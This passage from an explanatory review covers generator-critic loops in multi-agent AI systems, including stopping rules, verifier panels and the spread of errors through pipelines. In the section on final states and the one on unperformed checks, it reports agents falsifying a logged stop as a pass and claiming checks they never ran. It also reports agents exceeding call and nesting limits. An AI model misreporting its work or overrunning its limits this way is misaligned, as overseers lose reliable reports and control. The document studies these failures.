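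That evening, an agent rechecked its work after another agent objected, and discovered that it had passed another false lemma. It had assumed that if two functions give the same result after multiplication by some number, the functions must be equal. This can fail on a clock face, where one o'clock and seven o'clock are different times but doubling either gives two o'clock. The agent thought the step would have been valid if the functions had respected addition, but the lemma did not require that. The agent had overlooked a missing condition, much as readers of Erdős's 1995 paper could.

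These episodes suggest that a second reviewer can help even when it runs on the same model, at least if it does a calculation instead of rereading the argument. Anthropic gives selected examples, most chosen by Claude, and does not report how often reviewers passed false statements.

For a later experiment, Anthropic fixed the important statements in advance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The agents received 60 statements (the final theorem and 59 milestones) and the definitions those statements use. A grader checked each submission. With a fixed list, an agent stuck on a milestone can't replace it with an easier one, provided that the grader compares the submitted statement with the listed one.

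The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state than Fermat's theorem. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the classification lists all of them. Some belong to infinite families, including sixteen families "of Lie type", and the other 26 are individual "sporadic" groups. A formal statement has to define everything on the list. If a definition is too narrow, some group is missing from the list, so the theorem is false and nobody can prove it. If a definition is too broad, the theorem becomes easier and the kernel accepts a proof of it. A careless definition of "Lie type" that covered every simple group would make the classification trivial.

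Lean users worried about this statement long before AI could prove it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) contains a human-written version that defines most of the sporadic groups explicitly and leaves out the proofs. In a later online discussion (Carneiro and Commelin, 2024), Carneiro complained of definitions that are technically true but unhelpful, such as "the simple group with this very large number of elements". Commelin wanted people to write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

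In 2026, AI agents directed by engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents started from a blueprint and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. The kernel does not check whether the definitions describe the groups that mathematicians mean, so people still need to read the definitions.

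The project also shows that a proof checker can expose errors in its source material. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists typographical errors, wrong tables and missing conditions in the published proof, as well as 34 more serious deviations that the team had to resolve. A published lemma that lacks a condition may be false, and then the attempt to prove it fails. Erdős's problem 75 was different because the version that lacked the condition had a valid solution.

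### Inferring the intention or asking the user

A capable critic can work out what the user probably meant instead of taking the request literally. The Erdős study partly supports this, because Bloom's website explained most of the terms that Aletheia misread, and a trivial solution to a problem that Erdős considered worth posing is often a sign of a misreading.

But a critic that rejected solutions for being easy would also have rejected good work. Feng and colleagues say that the right expert could easily have resolved any of the open questions they answered, and that some of their new solutions are at the level of graduate exercises. A passing remark in a 1981 paper settles one of the 13 problems. An easy solution is therefore a reason to check the problem statement, but not to reject the answer.

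Inferred and invented requirements look alike because neither is in the request, but the critic has evidence for an inferred one. If the shop's existing software always applies thresholds before discounts, the critic can point to that code and ask for the same behaviour. If its only argument is that shops normally do it this way, it should report the requirement as an assumption and not change its verdict. Peng and colleagues found that newer, more capable models still invent requirements.

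Asking the user is the obvious alternative, and a simple calculation shows when it is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the critic's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)\,L > c.$$

Suppose the owner needs two minutes to answer a question about discounts, and a wrong guess leads to two hours of refunds and repairs. The critic should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, so even a strong model that is 95% sure should ask. By the same calculation, the critic shouldn't ask about everything, because thirty questions at two minutes each would take the owner an hour, and many of the answers would make no difference to any real order.

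Comparing several attempts at the same request can help a critic find the important questions to ask its owner. If the critic writes five programs from the request and they charge different amounts for a 54-euro basket with a 10% voucher, the request probably leaves something open, and the critic can ask the owner what that basket should cost. Agreement among the programs is much weaker evidence that the request is clear, because all five can share a misreading.

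Clarifying a vague problem statement helped resolve Erdős problem 728. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the statement on Bloom's website was vague, and it was unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős had intended. Participants in the site's forum worked out the intended version. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to it, and the problem was soon fully resolved. Although the first proof may have addressed a different version, it was useful because most of the remaining work was to identify what Erdős had intended.

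A critic that can only approve or ask for a revision has to send an unclear request back to the generator, which has no more information about the owner's intention than the critic does. The developer can add a third verdict that pauses the loop and sends the user a question. If the user is unavailable, for instance because the loop runs overnight, the generator can choose the most likely reading and state it at the top of the delivery: "The free-shipping threshold applies to the price before discounts." The owner can check that in a few seconds and correct it before any customer pays the wrong amount.

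## When the loop stops

Besides using the critic's approval or a round limit, developers end loops when drafts stop changing, a quality score stops rising, or an external check passes.

| Stopping rule | Why the loop may never stop | Why it may stop with a faulty artifact |
|---|---|---|
| The critic approves | the critic always finds another objection | the critic misses the fault |
| Drafts no longer change | the generator keeps rewriting, or alternates between two versions | the generator has settled on a mistake |
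| Quality no longer rises | the score keeps creeping up | the plateau is temporary, or the score ignores the fault |
| An external check passes | the task is too hard, or the check is wrong | the check does not cover the fault |
| Round limit | it always stops | the count has nothing to do with the artifact |

Many systems combine several rules. *AstroReview* (2025), which reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, stops when two successive drafts are nearly identical and their scores differ by less than one point, or after three rounds. It checks both the drafts and the scores because the generator sometimes responds to a serious comment with a trivial edit, and two scores can match by chance.

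### Why every loop needs a round limit

Termination means the loop ends, convergence means the drafts stop changing, and correctness means the artifact does what it should. A loop can have any one without the others. If successive drafts of the shipping program alternate between `>=` and `>`, they never converge, and the loop ends only when it reaches a limit. The drafts can also converge on a wrong program that the critic approves, because both agents misread the specification in the same way.

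*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves that a round limit guarantees termination. A counter goes up by one each round, and the program stops when the counter reaches the limit $T$, whatever the drafts and verdicts contain. A spending limit works in the same way if every round costs at least some fixed amount. No such proof works for the other rules, because each depends on something that may never happen. A round limit doesn't limit how long a round takes, so a model call that never returns needs its own time limit.

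Approval rules can be demanding. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes repairs and audits that repeat until the auditing agent returns "ACCEPT". In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the reviewer must find no flaws on its first pass and a second critic must agree immediately. Loops with stricter conditions will more often stop because they reach their limit, without approval.

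Some developers leave out the limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one, the program called the model again whenever its reply requested a web search, and added each reply to the next input. Nothing in the program forced the loop to end if the model kept requesting searches. Other projects had a limit, but it was outside the code path that repeated. The 68 cases are a lower bound, because the search covered only loops whose structure is visible in the code.

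Agents can also exceed a limit that is stated only in a prompt. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an author agent and a reviewer agent that translated a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In one version, ordinary code enforced the limits on each agent, and no agent exceeded them. In the other, the limits were only in the prompt, and one author pass made 67 model calls against a limit of 30.

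Dhruv and colleagues also separate termination from correctness. Their loop ends if the author agent reports that the work is complete, even without a final review, but the translation must still pass a numerical check and get a human's approval. The check first alters the translated file and confirms that the benchmark result changes, which shows that the benchmark uses the file. The unaltered file must then reproduce the reference value. The check can still miss errors. In one file, several runs replaced definitions of number types with plain integers, and every test passed because the translated code never used those definitions.

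Huang and Zhou say that loops in production usually settle after one or two critiques, but the right limit on rounds depends on the task. *ATLAS* (2026) turns compiled programs back into the intermediate code that compilers work with, and uses external checks to guide its revisions. The share of outputs that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% in five rounds, but only to 95.0% after seven, so its developers set the limit at five. TopOptAgents needed up to 12 retries on its hardest problem.

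More rounds may also be a poor use of money. In *GameAnything* (2026), where agents build computer games, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three rounds of refinement, at $1.90 per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 without refinement, at $0.26 per task.

### Six rounds of writing and criticism

Shrivastava also compared stopping rules in an experiment. A writer answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The writer and a critic both received about four passages with each question. The critic commented on the answer, and the writer revised it. A judge scored each draft from 0 to 1, combining four measures such as whether the passages supported the answer.

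Shrivastava ran six rounds once for each question and then applied every stopping rule to the same stored drafts, so differences between the rules cannot come from chance variation between drafts. Shrivastava used 20 questions to tune the rules and another 60 to test them.

To measure change, a program converts each draft into a vector $e_t$ that represents its meaning and calculates

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}).$$

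The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The loop stops after two distances in a row below 0.06, so it needs at least three drafts. These are the results on the test questions:

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – (score 0.670) |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | no change | 0.000 |
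| Stable drafts | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals combined | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The critic almost never approved a draft before the limit, so the approval rule hardly shortened the loop. The critic may have always found something to criticise, or it may have approved drafts without using the required wording. The published code, which is slightly simplified, counts a reply as an approval only if it begins with "APPROVED".

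Stopping when the drafts were stable saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved more, also with no detectable loss, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated rule. Among the rules that depended on the drafts, combining all the signals took the fewest rounds, but it more than doubled the token use because the judge had to score every draft.

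The first draft scored slightly higher than the sixth, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.17). Shrivastava concludes that iteration slightly hurt quality, which is more than the test supports. Five more rounds brought no measurable benefit on this task.

Choosing the best of the six drafts in hindsight raised the score by 0.115, and Shrivastava sees identifying that draft as the main open problem. Some of this gain probably comes from noise in the judge's scores. The judge scored each draft only once, so the highest of six scores would beat the last one on average even if all six drafts were equally good. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected advantage is about 1.27 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.09 would produce the whole gain. Scoring the chosen drafts again with a separate judge would show how much of the gain is real.

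The experiment is also limited because the same Llama model, with only 8 billion parameters, served as writer, critic and judge. HotpotQA answers are short, and a single draft can often answer the question, so longer work may benefit more from revision. The critic also did not check an artifact against a specification, where one small change can matter a great deal. Changing `>=` to `>` would probably move the vector very little, so the loop could count the drafts as stable while the critic is still correcting a boundary error.

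### Do repeated revisions settle down?

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, without a separate critic. They measured the edit distance between successive versions, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. At the model's default settings, the average distance closely followed the curve

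$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007.$$

The exponential part shrinks by about 60% with each revision, until only small changes remain. For every abstract, two revisions in a row eventually changed less than 2% of the text each, on average after 2.4 revisions. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping the loop at such a threshold.

A Gemini model preferred the tenth version to the original in all ten cases it judged. Nobody has tested whether the same decay occurs in code or in loops with several agents. The 2% threshold would be risky for code, because removing the equals sign from an otherwise correct shipping program changes less than 1% of its text.

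The prompt probably helped the abstracts settle, because it told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences alone. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user instead asked coding agents ten times in a row to refactor code that was already clean. Refactoring means improving a program's structure without changing what it does. Across five models and 60 codebases, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

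An unchanged draft also did not mean that the agent had finished. On small programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three turns on average, but its later edits totaled 6.7 times the length of the original program. GPT-5.4 never stopped within ten turns, and it removed an average of 13 elements it had added per program. A critic that always asks for another improvement could have the same effect as this simulated user.

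The number of errors found per round does not fall smoothly either. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a large change to a program of about 718,000 lines. An agent repeatedly compared the new code with a fixed specification and corrected what it found, until two audits in a row found nothing. The number of corrections in the 17 audits was:

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0.

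Stopping the loop when the count first dropped to 2 would have missed the next 62 corrections, more than half of the total. Some of those may have fixed errors that earlier corrections introduced. Abenhaïm, who also wrote the program, saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions, but the same model could still misread the specification the same way in two clean audits.

### The panel that could not approve

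*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes in detail a loop whose approval rule failed without anyone noticing. The system, also called Viva La Vida, searched for a proof in the theory of error-correcting codes. In the problem it worked on, Alice has a message that Bob must learn by exchanging bits with her, while an adversary erases some of the bits sent in either direction. Earlier work constructed a code that lets Bob recover the message when 3/5 of the bits are erased and proved that no code can do so at 2/3, but the exact threshold is unknown.

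The system worked like this:

1. A prover agent wrote an attempted proof, with help from further agents that it could start itself.
2. A coordinator decided whether the attempt claimed to be complete, but not whether it was correct.
3. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed any attempt that claimed to be complete. All three had to approve it.
4. If any of them did not, the prover received their reasons and tried again.
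5. Another agent extracted lemmas, small results that might be useful later, from the attempts and the reviews. A shared library stored them for later provers.

Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each time with a different model as prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached the three verifiers, which produced 36 reviews. No attempt received unanimous approval.

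Ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgement. In eight, the Claude verifier returned nothing the program could read, and in two the call to the model failed. The program recorded each failure as a rejection. Since all three verifiers had to approve a proof, a correct one could not have passed in 10 of the 12 rounds of review. The system gave no warning, and the records looked the same as if all three verifiers had found the proof wrong.

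Together, these design choices blocked almost every proof, though each was reasonable on its own. A technical failure should not let an unchecked proof through, and requiring unanimity is cautious for an open problem. Even much lower failure rates would block correct work. If each of three verifiers independently fails to return a usable reply 5% of the time, a unanimous panel blocks 14% of correct work for technical reasons alone.

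The panel did block some very doubtful claims. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed the threshold was exactly 2/3, and called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have accepted all three as solutions. GPT rejected them, which would have blocked them even if the program had ignored Claude's failures.

No expert has judged the three attempts, so we don't know for certain that Gemini was wrong. Xu and colleagues did not test repeated reviews by one model, so they cannot say whether a different model was needed or a second review by Gemini would have been enough.

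Of the 93 lemmas added to the library during the runs, 24 came from critiques of proof attempts that had just been rejected. The extracting agent kept only statements that its source both made and proved. That rule is sensible for a proof, but a critic often follows a wrong assumption to its conclusion to show that it fails. In one case, a verifier showed that an equation gave 4/9, not the 5/8 the proof needed. The library stored this correction as a standalone result, with no sign that it came from a refutation.

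Later provers saw these lemmas. Provers asked the library 1,469 questions, and 174 of the answers cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. Most of those answers went to the run with GPT as prover, which had never sent an attempt to the verifiers and so had no critiques of its own. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas misled any prover. The other 69 lemmas came from attempts that had not passed verification either, but they were stored as the prover had meant them.

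The extracting agent was much better at resisting bad proofs. Eight earlier attempts came from a test in which the prover was told to invent an argument and claim success. The agent took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt.

A limit on how deeply agents could be nested also failed. The prover could start agents that started further agents, and this was supposed to stop at a depth of five. The limit held in the run with GPT as prover, but Claude reached a depth of 8 and Gemini reached 108. Again, the problem was not visible in the output. A limit guarantees termination only if the program enforces it everywhere the loop can repeat.

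### Abstention is not rejection

If a critic cannot complete its review, the program should record an abstention rather than a rejection. *FinVerify* (2026), which checks claims made by financial agents, accepts a claim only if every required check passes and rejects it only if a check proves a violation. If no check proves a violation but one cannot finish, the result is "ABSTAIN".

Unanimity can work as a stopping rule if the program handles failures properly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models had to agree that a software specification was complete enough, and a provider's technical error never counted as a vote. In the first round, all three models accepted 4,989 specifications, about three quarters of the total.

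*One note in three* (2026) uses a different design to check suspected errors in medical notes. Two models vote on each one, and a tiebreak settles any disagreement. An unreadable reply leads to another opinion, whereas it would silently discard the finding if three voters had to agree. The tiebreak upheld the suspected error in 195 of 812 split votes.

Some technical failures look like ordinary verdicts. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checking program written by GPT-5.6 Sol that rejected all nine correct results in one task. The program expected structured data from a tool that returned a plain user ID, so it never checked the results. Recording only crashes and timeouts as abstentions would miss this kind of failure.

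When a critic abstains, the loop should repeat the review or use another critic, without asking the generator for a revision. Viva La Vida passed the verifiers' recorded reasons back to the prover, so the prover presumably received a message that Claude had returned no readable output as if it were feedback on the mathematics. If repeated reviews also fail, the loop should stop and alert somebody.

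A test before the run would probably have exposed the broken panel. Developers can submit several simple artifacts they know to be correct. A gate that accepts 70% of correct work would reject five correct artifacts in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so five rejections are a good reason to look for a technical fault.

### Blocking and minor objections

A critic that reports every possible improvement may never return a clean review. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a reviewer that checked specifications, plans and task lists for coding agents. It was told to expect no defects most of the time, but only 5 of its 111 reports were clean. It made 508 objections and classed 75 of them as blocking.

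The loop can stop once no objection blocks approval, and any minor objections can go to the user. For the shipping program, a missing member discount should block approval, but an unclear variable name should not. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies a similar rule to proofs. Models classify each suspected error as substantial, minor or not real, and only votes for "substantial" count towards rejecting the proof.

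One review without blocking objections may not be enough to stop the loop. In Abdo and Brom's projects, the reviewer raised blocking objections in 6 of the 30 reviews that followed a report with none on the same artifact. The artifact had changed between reviews, so the faults may have been new.

Requiring repeated approval gives more protection against accepting a wrong solution, but it also makes rejecting a correct one more likely. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) accepts a solution to an olympiad problem only if it passes the verifier five times. If a critic has a 70% chance of accepting a correct solution in each independent review, it has only a 17% chance of accepting it five times in a row. The pipeline therefore distinguishes critical errors from gaps in the justification, some of which are too small to matter to a mathematician.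 A later test of the same method, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), stopped without a solution after ten failed verifications in a row and allowed at most 30 iterations.

### The last draft or the best draft

Many loops deliver the last draft when they reach the limit, but revision can make the work worse. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became steadily less accurate as it revised its answers, while a vote among independent answers became more accurate with more samples. Accuracy probably fell during revision because earlier mistakes stay in the model's input and influence the next attempt.

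A loop can avoid losing a good draft by storing every version. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps the most promising proof so far and replaces it only if a comparison favours the new one. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which generates three-dimensional models as code, ranks all the judged rounds at the end and returns the highest-scoring one. It breaks ties by choosing the round with fewer errors under its fixed rules, then the earlier round.

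Choosing by a critic's score favours drafts that the critic overrates, so external checks should come first where they exist. Suppose the shipping program goes through three drafts, and the loop runs the three test orders from the earlier checklist on each:

| Draft | Comparison | Member discount | Test orders passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `>=` | missing | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | `>` | present | 3 of 3 |
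| 3, after a mistaken objection | `>=` | present | 2 of 3 |

If a loop limited to three rounds returns its last draft, the boundary error comes back. Returning the draft that passed the most tests instead gives the correct program, even though the critic never approved it.

### Reaching the limit without approval

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that every loop have named final states and never count an error as success. For a generator-critic loop, four states cover most cases:

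| How the loop ended | Status | What the user should receive |
|---|---|---|
| The critic approved | approved | the approved draft and any minor objections |
| The limit passed with blocking objections open | not approved | the best draft, its test results and the open objections |
| The drafts settled but the critic still objects | disputed | the draft, the disputed requirement and an input that fails, if there is one |
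| A critic returned no usable verdict | not reviewed | the draft, the technical error and the results of the checks that did run |

Ordinary code should record the status, because an agent may change it to keep working. In one of the projects that Abdo and Brom studied, the agent in charge found an undeclared change to the files and logged a stop, as its instructions required. Seconds later it ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent kept working.

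## How an undetected error travels through a pipeline

In a pipeline, an approved artifact becomes the next agent's input. If a critic approves a specification that contains an error, the error spreads like this:

1. An agent misstates a requirement while turning the request into a specification.
2. The critic overlooks the mismatch and approves the specification.
3. Later agents write the program, the tests and the documentation from the specification.
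4. Their critics compare each of these with the specification and correctly report that they match.

An agent can adopt an error without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts a false claim as adopted if an agent's output states it or would no longer hold without it. For example, a test that expects free shipping on a 50-euro order depends on a threshold rule without stating it, so searching the files for the wording of the false claim would not find the test.

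### Three approvals for a wrong threshold

Suppose the shop owner's request (orders over 50 euros ship free, others pay 5 euros, and members pay half) goes through three agents, each with its own critic. The first agent writes a specification:

- Shipping is free from 50 euros.
- Below that, it costs 5 euros.
- Members pay half the charge.

The second agent writes the program:

```python
def shipping_charge(total, member):
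    if total >= 50:
        return 0.00
    return 2.50 if member else 5.00
```

The third agent writes tests from the specification. One of them expects a charge of 0.00 for an order of exactly 50 euros.

| Stage | What the critic compares | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | request and specification | approved | no, "over 50" has become "from 50" |
| Program | specification and program | approved | yes |
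| Tests | specification, tests and results | approved | yes, and every test passes |

Only the first critic made a mistake. The second and third never had the request, so they could not have caught the error. The owner still receives three approvals and a passing test at the exact boundary, which looks like careful work. If the first critic misses 20% of such errors, 20% get through all three stages.

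Later critics can also introduce the error into correct work. Suppose the programmer happens to write `total > 50`, as the owner wanted. The second critic should reject this, because "from 50" in the specification includes 50, and the programmer will then change it to `>=`. The critic has applied the specification correctly, but the program no longer does what the owner requested.

### Errors that surface when the code runs

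If the programmer misspells the name `total`, the program crashes on its first run with an error message that shows the line, whether or not a critic noticed the mistake. This is why revision in Ishay and Lee's experiment removed nearly all the programs that did not compile, but not the ones that returned a wrong solution.

A specification error can surface in the same way if it conflicts with something outside the documents. Suppose the specification requires the program to read a customer's membership from a column that the shop's database does not have. The program will fail when it runs on the shop's data, although tests with made-up customer records would miss the problem. The wrong threshold conflicts only with one word in the owner's request, so running the program will not expose it unless somebody takes the expected charge from that request. Similarly, the TopOptAgents program with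 the wrong constraint ran and converged, and only the last critic noticed the error.

### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. The latest version of the study applies it to 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The tasks include programming, mathematics and general computer work.

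Six experts first read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five of the systems. They labelled the failures they saw without starting from a list of expected ones, compared the labels across systems, and continued until further traces revealed no new types of failure. This took each expert over 20 hours. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces, in three rounds of five, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

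OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection using these definitions and some worked examples. On traces that people had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. The shares below are therefore approximate.

| Category | Types of failure and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | repeated steps 15.7%, unaware of stopping conditions 12.4%, disobeyed task specification 11.8%, lost conversation history 2.8%, disobeyed role 1.5% | 44.2% |
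| Misalignment between agents | actions that do not match the reasoning 13.2%, drift from the task 7.4%, assuming instead of asking 6.8%, conversation reset 2.2%, ignored input 1.9%, withheld information 0.85% | 32.4% |
| Task verification | incorrect verification 9.1%, missing or incomplete verification 8.2%, premature termination 6.2% | 23.5% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs. We can't conclude from them that 11.8% of runs disobeyed the task specification.

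The category of system design issues, called specification issues in an earlier version, is also much wider than specification error as used here. It includes repeating a step and not knowing when to stop, but an agent that does either may still deliver exactly what the user asked for. The closest match is disobeying the task specification, and such errors can begin when an agent makes an assumption instead of asking. MAST does not record which failure caused which, so it shows that agents make these mistakes and that checks miss them, but not how far a mistake travels through a pipeline.

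In one of the study's examples, ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and went through ChatDev's review phases but was unusable. It had runtime bugs, and nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. In another example, the user asked for a Wordle game "without having a fixed word bank" that picks a new word each day, but ChatDev produced one with a fixed word list. Compiling the code would not reveal this mistake, but a critic that compared the program with the request could have found it easily.

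Cemri and colleagues then added a step to ChatDev that checks the work against the task's high-level objective. They report a 15.6% improvement in task success on a set of 30 programming problems, including chess, tic-tac-toe and Sudoku. That is a gain of at most about five programs, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how much such a check would help elsewhere.

A well-organised pipeline can still have weak checks. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures because it has separate review and testing phases.

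The traces come from models that are now old, mostly GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some from the much weaker CodeLlama 7B. Current models probably repeat fewer steps and follow instructions better, so the shares are not a reliable description of pipelines in late 2026.

### Reports of checks that did not happen

Some critics in these traces had instructions to verify the work thoroughly but only checked whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained. If such a critic reports that it has verified the program, the next agent will trust the program more than it should. In the project Abdo and Brom describe, an agent went further and tried to change a stop recorded in the log to a pass.

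The evidence shows that coding agents sometimes claim to have run checks they never ran, but not how often. MAST gives no rate because none of its 14 failure types is specifically a false report of a check. Such a report could count as incorrect verification or as an action that does not match the agent's reasoning, but both types include many other failures. Abdo and Brom's case is a single incident.

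A developer can avoid relying on the agent's report by having ordinary code run the tests and save the command, the output and the exact version of the file. The version matters because a truthful report can go out of date. If the tests passed on the second draft and the pipeline delivers the third, "all tests pass" is true of the second draft, which the owner never receives.

### How far a planted error spreads

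To measure directly how an error spreads, Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks. The notice was a plausible but outdated announcement that a data source had moved. They counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, excluding those that explicitly rejected it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the erroneous notice by the end, even in set-ups with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. How the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. Where a central agent directed the others, it spread to all of them once the central agent had adopted it. Where every agent could read every message, it reached the whole group within three steps.

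The notice could spread more easily than an ordinary mistake because it was part of an agent's instructions. When the experimenters inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where the rate was 47%. The two tests measured different outcomes, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that agents are more likely to trust a false statement if it comes with authority, and an approved specification has a lot of authority.

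Xie and colleagues also model the spread mathematically. Let $\beta$ be the chance that one agent passes the error to another in a round, $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it, and $\rho(A)$ the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly messages feed back through it. A small error should grow when

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

This criterion is not much use for a one-way pipeline. If no message returns to an earlier agent, $\rho(A)$ is zero, and the formula predicts no growth however likely each agent is to pass the error on, even though an error in the specification can still reach every later stage. The useful number there is $\beta$ itself, which was 0.92 for a layered network in their data, with $\delta$ at only 0.005.

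### A chain in which errors seemed to shrink

Errors do not always grow as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers. A scoring program split every answer into single claims and rated how well known facts supported them. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

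The experiment did not include chains without the original prompt, so it does not establish that passing the prompt on helped. The order of the models is a bigger problem. The published averages are consistent only if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The last agent's score in the three-agent chains is identical to Llama's overall score. Llama may have written answers that scored better regardless of what it received from the other models.

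Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a claim and 7.3% made it worse. Another 15.2% deleted a claim or wrongly revised a correct one. A missing sentence may not matter much in an essay about DNA, but in a specification it could be the one that states the member discount. Critics are also worse at noticing omissions than wrong statements.

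### What a central checker changes

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in either a central agent or one of its workers and compared how far they spread. In CrewAI, a claim planted in the manager reached 100% of the agents, but one planted in a worker reached only 15.9%. In LangGraph, the figures were 100% and 9.7%. A central agent can therefore stop most errors that come from workers, but if it makes the error itself, every agent receives it. In a pipeline built around a specification, the agent that writes the specification is in much the same position as the manager.

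*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one structure, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator divided up the work and cross-checked the results. The paper reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for the separate agents and 4.4 with the coordinator, relative to a single agent.

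These numbers are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination, not how many more tasks go wrong. The success rates give a much less dramatic picture:

| Structure | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, no cross-check | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Coordinator with cross-check | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |

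The coordinator offset the losses from splitting the work without any check, but on average the team did no better than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns. The coordinated team scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, but 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the last. Writing a specification, then a program, then tests is closer to the planning game.

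The coordinator seemed to reduce information loss. With a coordinator, agents failed to use earlier facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% when they worked separately. But the coordinator both assigned and checked the work, so Kim and colleagues cannot tell how much of any benefit came from the checking.

Debates give a less favourable result. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The agents ran on open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Arranging them in a hierarchy made their answers swing back and forth less but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Letting them look up evidence helped far more, reducing failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

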